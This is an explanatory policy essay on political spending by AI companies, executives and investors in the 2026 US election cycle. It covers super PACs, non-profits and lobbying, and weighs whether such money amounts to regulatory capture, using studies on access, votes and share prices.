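# Limiting AI Firms' Political Spending to Reduce Regulatory Capture

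## The kinds of political spending and how AI firms use them

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on US politics in the 2026 election cycle, while Congress and state legislatures were deciding how to regulate the industry. Limiting that spending is one proposed way to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. The proposal combines three tools. Pay-to-play rules, which already exist in finance, bar a firm from paid government business for a period after the firm or its key staff donate to an official who can influence who gets that business. Disclosure rules make political donors and spenders public. Lobbying limits restrict paid contact with lawmakers and officials.

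The case for these tools rests on five premises: political money changes what lawmakers and regulators do, the changes leave the public worse off, limits alter how firms and their staff behave, firms cannot easily get the same influence in ways the rules still allow, and courts allow the limits to stand.

None of the five has a single answer for all political money, because US law treats a cheque to a candidate, an advertisement about a candidate and a lobbyist's salary quite differently. The AI industry used all three kinds of spending between late 2024 and the end of 2026. Most of the money related to the dispute over whether Congress should set national AI rules that override state laws, and how strict those rules should be.

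### Contributions to candidates and parties

A contribution is money or help that someone gives to a candidate, party or political committee. Federal law caps contributions to candidates. In the 2026 cycle an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general election. Campaigns must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200.

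Corporations may not give to federal candidates, but they can sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions from employees and gives candidates up to $5,000 each per election. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up a PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), AnthroPAC plans to give to candidates of both parties, and federal law caps each employee's contributions to the PAC at $5,000 a year.

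Many states have different rules. Virginia lets companies give state candidates as much as they like, California limits corporate contributions, and Texas bans them.

Federal caps keep these sums small. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, lists Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, as the congressional candidate who received the most from AI-industry donors, with $231,300. Tom Emmer, a Republican House member from Minnesota, came next with $221,000, then Senator Susan Collins of Maine with about $215,000. Roughly thirty people would each have to give the legal maximum to reach a total like that. Party committees can accept larger cheques, and they received more. A joint fundraising committee led by House Speaker Mike Johnson received $3.9 million, and the Republican National Committee received about $2.4 million. The Democratic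 committees for the Senate and House received $703,400 and $612,925.

Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that the technology industry's election money used to come mainly from executives' individual donations and corporate PACs. She described the newer methods as "a real experiment" (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

### Independent expenditures and super PACs

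The use of independent expenditures has changed. An independent expenditure is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate or party. Individuals, companies and unions may spend unlimited amounts this way. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains that a group must disclose spending of at least $10,000 within 48 hours. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the deadline is 24 hours and the threshold is $1,000.

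The usual vehicle is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures and must name its donors. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?* sums up the bargain: a super PAC can take unlimited money from people, companies and unions, but it cannot give directly to campaigns or coordinate with them. So a corporation that may not hand a Senate candidate one dollar may hand $50 million to a super PAC that does nothing except advertise for that candidate. (Companies that hold federal contracts are an exception. They may not contribute to super PACs either.)

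Under these rules, the cryptocurrency industry spent $130 million on the 2024 elections and $170.5 million in 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Its main super PAC, Fairshake, built a large fund, backed friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. The largest AI political network copied this strategy and shares a strategist with Fairshake.

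That network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. A lead committee of the same name raises the money and passes much of it to two others: Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's final spending at $37.6 million across 50 federal races. Of this, $18.8 million supported Republicans and $10.6 million supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and ran for the U.S. House. That is about 35 times what all AI-linked donors together gave to Senator Sullivan.

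The network says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation", let China pull ahead in AI or slow the spread of AI's benefits, as well as the people who support such policies. In practice, it wants a national framework that would override stricter state laws. The news outlet NOTUS calls "national framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws, and notes that two attempts to do this failed in Congress in 2025.

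Four people supplied almost all the lead committee's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, bringing the committee's total for the whole cycle to $75.1 million. The affiliates raised little from outside donors: $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway to Think Big, and $250,000 from the investor Joe Lonsdale's company, Lonsdale Enterprises, to American Mission.

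The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting its affiliated non-profit, but the lead committee's own filing for the year showed $50.3 million. By April 2026 the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites federal filings for a figure of $125 million, but the itemised gifts in those filings total $75.1 million. The difference is presumably pledges or money that went to the non-profit, and the public cannot check either.

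Public First, the rival network, formed later in 2025 in direct response to Leading the Future. It has three super PACs. Public First PAC is bipartisan. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, supports Republicans. The network says it wants stronger safeguards on AI, and it opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal protections replace them. Citation Needed's *Networks* records critics' reply that Anthropic, the network's best-known backer, is promoting rules that would suit its own business. Leading the Future, whose donors own large stakes in AI companies, faces the same suspicion. In both cases, the concern about regulatory capture is that an industry is paying to shape its own regulation.

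The last separate total for Public First's spending is $20.8 million, from July 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a later figure for all AI super PACs together, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on White's tracker. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million leaves roughly $41 million for Public First and every smaller committee. One of the smaller committees, You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen created, spent $3.3 million to support Bores.

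The two big networks put most of their money into primaries, where turnout is low and one party often dominates the district. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who came second. Other tallies put the two networks' spending on that race at about $23 million, and NPR put the total from all AI and technology groups above $29 million. Leading the Future's largest general-election commitment was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. The network finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

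Separate Democratic and Republican arms let the same donors appeal to both parties' voters at once. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found Think Big praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both messages. Public First's super PACs also ran ads that supported or criticized President Trump depending on the audience. The ads Koltai compared did not mention AI.

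AI super PACs spent $79 million, which is a lot for an industry that had none before August 2025, but only about 2 percent of outside spending on congressional races. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts $3.2 billion of outside spending in the general election races called by mid-November and another $777 million in the primaries.

### Non-profits and the terms of Anthropic's gifts

Both networks also have a 501(c)(4) group, a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. These groups may do some political work and generally need not name their donors to the public. Anyone, including a company, may give them any amount. But supporting or opposing candidates may not be a group's "primary" purpose, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending.

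Much political advertising falls outside that definition. NOTUS explains that a non-profit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and judge their record on AI. As long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file a yearly tax return stating the total it raised. Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to phone him about AI safeguards. Viewers might well take that for a campaign ad, but it does not necessarily count as one for tax purposes.

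The two networks move money between their super PACs and non-profits in opposite directions. Leading the Future, a super PAC with named donors, gave $5 million to its non-profit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter regulation. Build American AI can also raise money from other donors without naming them. In the Public First network, the non-profit funds the super PACs. By the eve of the election, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC, according to the filings Koltai cites. The super PACs name Public First Action as the donor of this $24.3 million, as the law requires, but Public First Action can keep its own donors private.

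Public First Action said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic is the only large donor to have publicly identified itself. It gave $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy, and another $20 million in July.

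By Anthropic's account, this money could not pay for campaign advertisements, though many news outlets assumed it would. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred Public First Action from using its first gift to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor the group had mentioned the restriction before, and Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked whether the gift was compatible with the ban on contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift, it described the terms more broadly, saying that both donations could pay only for public education and policy work, and not for helping or hurting candidates at any level of government.

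If that is right, the $24.3 million came entirely from other people, most of whom the public cannot identify. But the restriction does not completely separate Anthropic's money from the elections. A 501(c)(4) group has to keep election work below about half of its budget, so every dollar it spends on education allows it to spend nearly another dollar from other donors on elections. Anthropic's $40 million may also have saved those donors from paying for the education work. The size of both effects will be clearer once the group files its 2026 tax return. Transformer describes a third benefit that cost nothing, which is that for two months the belief that Anthropic backed the super PACs made them look like a match for Leading the Future, and neither organisation corrected it.

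### Meta's committees in the states

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI, instead spent company money and focused on state legislatures, which had passed most of the AI laws then in force. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a bipartisan super PAC that fights state AI bills the company considers onerous. Axios adds, citing the New York Times, that Meta was putting $65 million into two more committees, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The $45 million and $65 million figures come from separate reports and may overlap. Meta also started a California-only committee and promised it tens of millions of dollars to back candidates friendly to the technology industry. Google joined Meta in funding another super PAC for California's legislative races.

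*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts AI money in state races at more than $20 million by August, most of it from Meta and Google. This is in addition to the $79 million total for House and Senate seats. Leading the Future also funded a committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where AI regulation was in dispute.

### Gifts linked to the president

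An inaugural gift is money for the committee that organises a new president's inauguration. Limits on campaign contributions do not apply because the election is over. Companies and individuals other than foreign nationals may give any amount, and the committee has 90 days after the ceremony to disclose the names of donors who gave $200 or more. Presidents have often set their own limits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that Donald Trump dropped this custom after winning the 2024 election, and that AI companies were among the corporations that then gave his committee millions of dollars. The centre, which campaigns for stricter election-finance law, says the industry's heavy political spending began with these gifts. It calls the fundraising an invitation to bribery and says the industry got clear returns in policy influence. These are an advocate's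 conclusions, and a favourable decision that follows a gift does not by itself show that the gift bought it.

Unlike the other kinds of political spending, an inaugural gift goes to someone who already holds power or is about to, so the donor cannot be trying to help them win. The donor may want goodwill or access, or may not want to be the only large company missing from the list of donors.

The industry kept giving after the inauguration. White's tracker lists $42 million from AI-industry sources under Trump's name for the 2026 cycle, a fifth of all the giving it records, although he was not on the ballot. Citation Needed's *Elections* explains that the tracker counts committees focused on supporting a politician together with the politician's own campaign. Federal caps limit gifts to campaigns, so nearly all of the $42 million must have gone to supporting committees. The president's super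 PAC, MAGA Inc., is much larger than the AI networks. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that it spent about $471 million in the cycle, more than $170 million of it in the last three weeks. Outside the super PACs, a 501(c)(4) group under Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, told reporters that it planned to spend $100 million. Transformer counts that group among Public First's opponents.

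### Lobbying

Lobbying is paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence their decisions, and the work that supports that contact. Any company may lobby, using its own staff or hired firms, and federal law doesn't limit what it pays them. Each quarter, lobbyists must publish roughly how much a client spent, which bills and issues they worked on, and which chamber or agency they contacted, but not which officials they met. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a count the non-profit Issue One made for NPR. That is more than Leading the Future's super PACs spent on the whole election cycle, and lobbying also continues in years without elections.

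### Company money and personal money

A rule that restricts a company may not restrict its president or investors, so it matters whose money was spent. Published totals often don't distinguish between them. White's page on Leading the Future attributes $50 million to a venture capital firm and $25 million to an AI company, but the entries under those totals are personal gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which labels donors by type, shows Perplexity as the only organisation among the lead committee's top donors.

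Public First PAC also relied on donations from individuals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that it raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

| Recipient | From companies | From individuals in their own names | Original donors not public |
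|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its super PACs | $0.35 million (Perplexity, Lonsdale Enterprises) | $75.5 million (Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, Conway) | – |
| Public First's three super PACs | – | More than $2 million, from Amodei and AI company staff | $24.3 million, through Public First Action |
| Public First Action (non-profit) | $40 million (Anthropic, not for use in elections) | – | More than $60 million by June 2026, part of which it passed to the super PACs |
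| Meta's state-level committees | $45 million to one committee, $65 million reported for two others | – | – |

Elon Musk is hard to place in such a table. His company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts his spending on the 2026 midterms at $446 million, several times the total of the table's second column of gifts. But his political interests extend well beyond AI, and most counts of AI money leave him out. White's total of $207 million from AI-industry sources to 851 federal recipients plainly excludes him.

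Other totals differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million covers what AI firms and a few key individuals gave to the industry's super PACs and non-profits. The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) lists $237 million raised by June by 17 committees across the wider technology industry, but only $54 million spent. White's $207 million includes the gifts to Trump's committees and $23.8 million to Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, which has some of the same donors. The $79 million figure comes closest to what AI super PACs spent on persuading voters in federal races.

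The effect of any limit depends on whether it covers individuals as well as companies. Companies supplied less than half of 1 percent of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed, so a ban on corporate giving would have had almost no effect on that network, though it would have stopped Meta's committees. A rule that also counted personal gifts from a firm's executives would apply to Brockman and Amodei. It would apply to Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave twice as much as the Brockmans, only if it also covered investors in AI companies.

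## What counts as regulatory capture

Critics accuse both Leading the Future and Public First of paying for regulation that suits their donors. Whether that would count as regulatory capture depends on the definition, and scholars have used the term in both a narrow and a wider sense.

### Stigler's account and the wider one

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. On this view, established companies want rules because rules can keep rivals out. If a government requires a licence, for example, a large company can afford the lawyers and paperwork, but a newcomer may not be able to, so the large company can charge more. Customers rarely organise to stop this because each loses only a little, while each protected company gains a lot.

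Law professor Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should pass fewer laws about particular technologies and rely on general ones, such as those on fraud and liability for injuries.

Later researchers pointed out that an industry can also benefit when rules are weak, unenforced or never passed. They also looked beyond regulatory agencies to legislatures, courts and the White House. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues adopted this wider meaning and observed that most people in AI policy debates still use the narrow one. Under the narrow meaning, a company can be guilty of capture for backing strict rules but never for blocking them. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations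 of capture, particularly those from companies with their own interests at stake. Their examples include a 2023 statement by Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later became Leading the Future's largest donors.

### A definition in two parts

Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. If legislators write a bad law without any help from industry, that is an ordinary policy failure. There is also no capture if a company lobbies for a harmful law and loses, or lobbies for a good law and wins.

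The first part is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what goals regulation should serve, and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The others included innovation, fairness, competitiveness and privacy, which can conflict. Two people could agree on every fact about a light-touch AI law and still disagree about whether it was capture or good policy.

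The second part is hard to prove because companies and officials mostly deal with each other in private. Even a full record of their meetings and payments would not be proof, since the official may have agreed with the company all along. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry supports academics who "genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Political donors can likewise choose candidates who already agree with them, so proving that a donation influenced a vote means working out how the legislator would have voted without the money.

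### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts picked each of the six most common channels, plus donations and gifts. The last column shows which of the three proposed tools could limit each channel.

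| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) | Tools that could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | Lobbying limits, in part |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct contact with officials | 13 | Lobbying limits, disclosure |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 | None |
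| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 | None |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 | None |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 | None |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for candidates and officials | 4 | Pay-to-play rules, disclosure |

Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That is no longer true of the largest developers.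 The other said that when training a model costs a billion dollars, regulation adds little to the barrier newcomers already face.

The low count for donations is also dated. The interviews took place about 18 months before the first AI super PAC launched, and a fifth expert predicted that donations would become important later. One interviewee mentioned a 2023 announcement by Andreessen Horowitz that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. The interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, officials were already reacting to the prospect of this money before much of it had been spent.

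Agenda-setting, the most common answer, doesn't require political donations. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, and counted ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. Leach found that senators adopted three of the industry's themes: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. At the first hearing, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

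Other examples in the paper are weaker. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker made his remark two hearings before the executive did. Some senators evidently held these views before the witnesses testified.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, gives a larger catalogue of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection their own group had built, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

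Before their discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. The choice of articles also affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the group's own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Some of the mechanisms fall outside the two-part definition. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, may do harm without influencing a policymaker. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms changed any regulation, so the 249 instances are best read as examples of conduct that could lead to capture.

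Very few of the channels in either study are forms of political spending. The three proposed tools target political contributions and lobbying, two of the 27 mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list. Disclosure rules might also expose who pays for some public campaigns. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, five months before Leading the Future launched, so this study too provides little evidence about super PACs.

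Neither set of counts measures how strong a channel is. Donations could matter more than their four mentions suggest, especially if they make officials more willing to take a company's calls or listen to its experts. But even a complete ban on political spending by AI companies would leave them free to fund research, withhold information and send famous executives to testify.

### The push to override state AI laws

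Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Leading the Future's proposed national framework would preempt state AI laws. In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

The Trump administration then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission,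 which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have been working on a compromise in the House. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI,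 protect children and apply their general laws. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a national minimum, or "floor", that would leave stricter state laws in place.

Congress had passed none of this by the end of November 2026, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. The industry had also lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

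So far, Congress has produced no outcome that could count as capture. If it passes an override, its content will matter more than the fact that it passed. A single set of rules has advantages. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees named legal certainty as a goal of regulation in the public interest, and another named regulatory certainty as something companies want for themselves. But an override that removed state protections and put little in their place would be very different from a floor, which would add protection in states that have none, though the phrase "national framework" could describe either.

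The executive order is an actual outcome close to what Leading the Future's donors want, but it is hard to show that the industry caused it. AI companies and investors have given heavily to committees that support Trump, but he may have opposed regulation anyway. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his continuing opposition as an obstacle to agreement in Congress.

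Colorado comes closer to meeting the definition. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". If EPIC is right about the law's effect, and if xAI's suit helped cause the change, this was capture. But no limit on political spending would have prevented that suit.

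### A developer that pays for stricter rules

Suppose an AI developer's executives fund candidates who favour mandatory safety testing, and those candidates win and pass a testing law. Dario Amodei's gift to Public First PAC makes this a realistic scenario. Under Stigler's account, such a law is immediately suspect.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons why a company might want stricter rules. It may sincerely care about public safety, or it may see a political advantage in supporting regulation while its competitors are behaving in unpopular ways. It may also want the law to require what it already does, which would raise its competitors' costs but hardly change its own. The researchers add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so a developer's donations may not match what its lobbyists are asking for.

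The law is capture if industry influence produced the tests and they do little except burden smaller rivals. If the tests prevent enough harm to justify the burdens they impose, including any loss of competition, the law serves the public. Both conclusions hold whether the sponsors were sincere or cynical. Likewise, if a candidate takes Leading the Future's money and votes against the tests, the vote harms the public only if the tests were worth having.

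A law can also unintentionally become a barrier to competition. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many proposals apply only to models above some technical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. As the technology advances, more models pass the threshold, and the law begins to apply to smaller firms that may not be able to comply. A rule that was reasonable when it passed could end up protecting the largest developers, so whether it harms the public may change over time.

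### Useful advice that also suits the adviser

Thresholds also show why technical advice is hard to judge. Ball reports that many of them were set before reasoning models arrived. These models get much of their ability from additional, later training, so some of the most advanced models would have escaped the rules. A developer that explained this to a regulator would be improving the rule. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A regulator without its own experts would have trouble telling the two kinds of advice apart.

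The same adviser often gives both useful information and arguments that serve a company's interests. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The staffer said they offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that served the company.

The sensible way to apply this definition is to compare each provision of a rule with what the regulator would probably have written alone. Advice that corrects a mistake and leaves the public better off is not capture, even if the company giving it profits. If the same company also obtained an unjustified exemption in that meeting, the exemption would be capture, even if the rule as a whole was an improvement.

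### Whether regulators can do without the industry's knowledge

Many people in AI policy think that keeping developers at a distance would do more harm than capture does. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports two arguments for involving them. Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that governments are so far behind that they often "don't know what questions to ask". Developers know things that outsiders don't about new capabilities and how well safety tests work, and he warned that rules written without this knowledge would fail or even cause harm. Nathan Leamer, who heads Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, said that excluding the industry leads to "ignorant policy".

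Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that opposes corporate influence on government, took the other side, but he still said that the government should collect as much information from companies as possible. He said that they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". The disagreement is about who should control the process after companies have shared what they know.

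The case for consulting AI companies is strong. Ball lists tasks that only the developers of the most advanced models could take primary responsibility for, including making models resistant to misuse and giving the government access for testing before release. Wei and colleagues also say some industry participation is desirable. But a regulator that depends on companies for information is easier for them to influence. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and paying for research that doesn't rely on industry money, so that officials can check what companies tell them.

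Chilukuri himself blamed the "broken campaign finance system" and the movement of staff between government and industry for destroying the trust that cooperation needs. Donations carry no technical information, and a company barred from donating could still send its engineers to brief a regulator. The argument from expertise is therefore a good reason to be careful about restricting lobbying, which is often how technical knowledge reaches officials, but it barely supports unlimited election spending.

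## What political money buys

Limits on political money can prevent regulatory capture only if the money affects what officials do. It could do so in four ways. Donors may get meetings that other people can't, legislators may vote differently after receiving donations, campaign spending may change who wins elections, and lawmakers may drop a bill because they fear that an industry will spend against them. The evidence that donations bring access is fairly good, but the evidence that they change votes is weak. The AI groups put most of their money into advertising, so the effects on elections and on dropped bills matter more for them, and there is much less research on those.

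### Access to officials

Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so they would probably get more meetings than other people even if the money made no difference. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical.

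In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, asking them to meet about a dozen CREDO supporters in each district. All these supporters had donated to political campaigns, but only a randomly chosen third of the emails called them "active political donors", while the rest called them "concerned constituents".

Slightly under half of the offices agreed to some kind of meeting, whether the groups were described as donors or constituents, but those described as donors were more likely to meet senior people. A member of Congress or chief of staff met 12.5 percent of the groups described as donors (eight offices) and 2.4 percent of those described as constituents (three offices). Counting other senior staff as well, the figures were 18.8 percent and 5.5 percent. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the numbers of meetings were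 small.

The emails didn't mention any donations to the member in question. Kalla and Broockman suggest that offices may see any donor as a possible future donor, or as someone who might otherwise help an opponent. They also think that people who hand over large cheques in person probably get at least as much attention. But the experiment provides little evidence about policy, because only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether the meetings mattered.

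Another experiment, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, found no advantage for donors in how local governments in five states responded to freedom of information requests (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The two results are compatible because the law requires officials to answer records requests, but members of Congress can turn down meetings.

A large AI developer can probably meet senior officials without donating. Donations may therefore improve its access less than they did for CREDO's supporters, and may help a small company or an individual investor more.

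### Votes in Congress

If contributions bought votes, donors would get very large returns on small sums. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that it was still true three decades later. Defence contractors gave candidates and parties $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. One estimate cited in the paper implies that $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, a return of about 26,000 to one.

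Companies did not behave as if such returns were available. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal maximum.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. They then analyzed how often each House member voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with more than 30 points for a change in the party holding the seat. When they compared each member's record across years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

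This is good evidence that a bigger donation rarely changes a vote on a major bill. But the method would miss donors' influence if they gave similar sums every cycle and the legislator always voted their way. It also leaves out decisions made before a vote, such as which bills a committee drops and which exemptions it adds. Kalla and Broockman also point out that if donors give most to legislators who would otherwise oppose them, money could be changing votes even though the data showed no link.

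Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that people donate to campaigns for much the same reasons they give to charity, because they care about the cause and can afford it. That explanation is plausible for the 2000 elections, when about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each. It is harder to apply to Leading the Future's four very large donors, though they too may have given out of conviction.

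### Whether donors profit

Share prices offer a broader test than votes. If investors expect a company to benefit in any way from its political connections, its shares should rise when a politician it supported wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch describe such a test in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They looked at very close elections in which a company's PAC supported one candidate and not the other. Luck largely decides such elections, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble those that backed narrow losers.

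Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. A company's share price rose by an average of 0.05 percent when a candidate it had backed won, a change that could easily be chance. A second test used betting odds from 119 Senate races and also found no significant effect.

The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value, but donations could still be very profitable. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.3 percent would be $3 million, or 800 times what the company gave, and the study could have missed a return that large.

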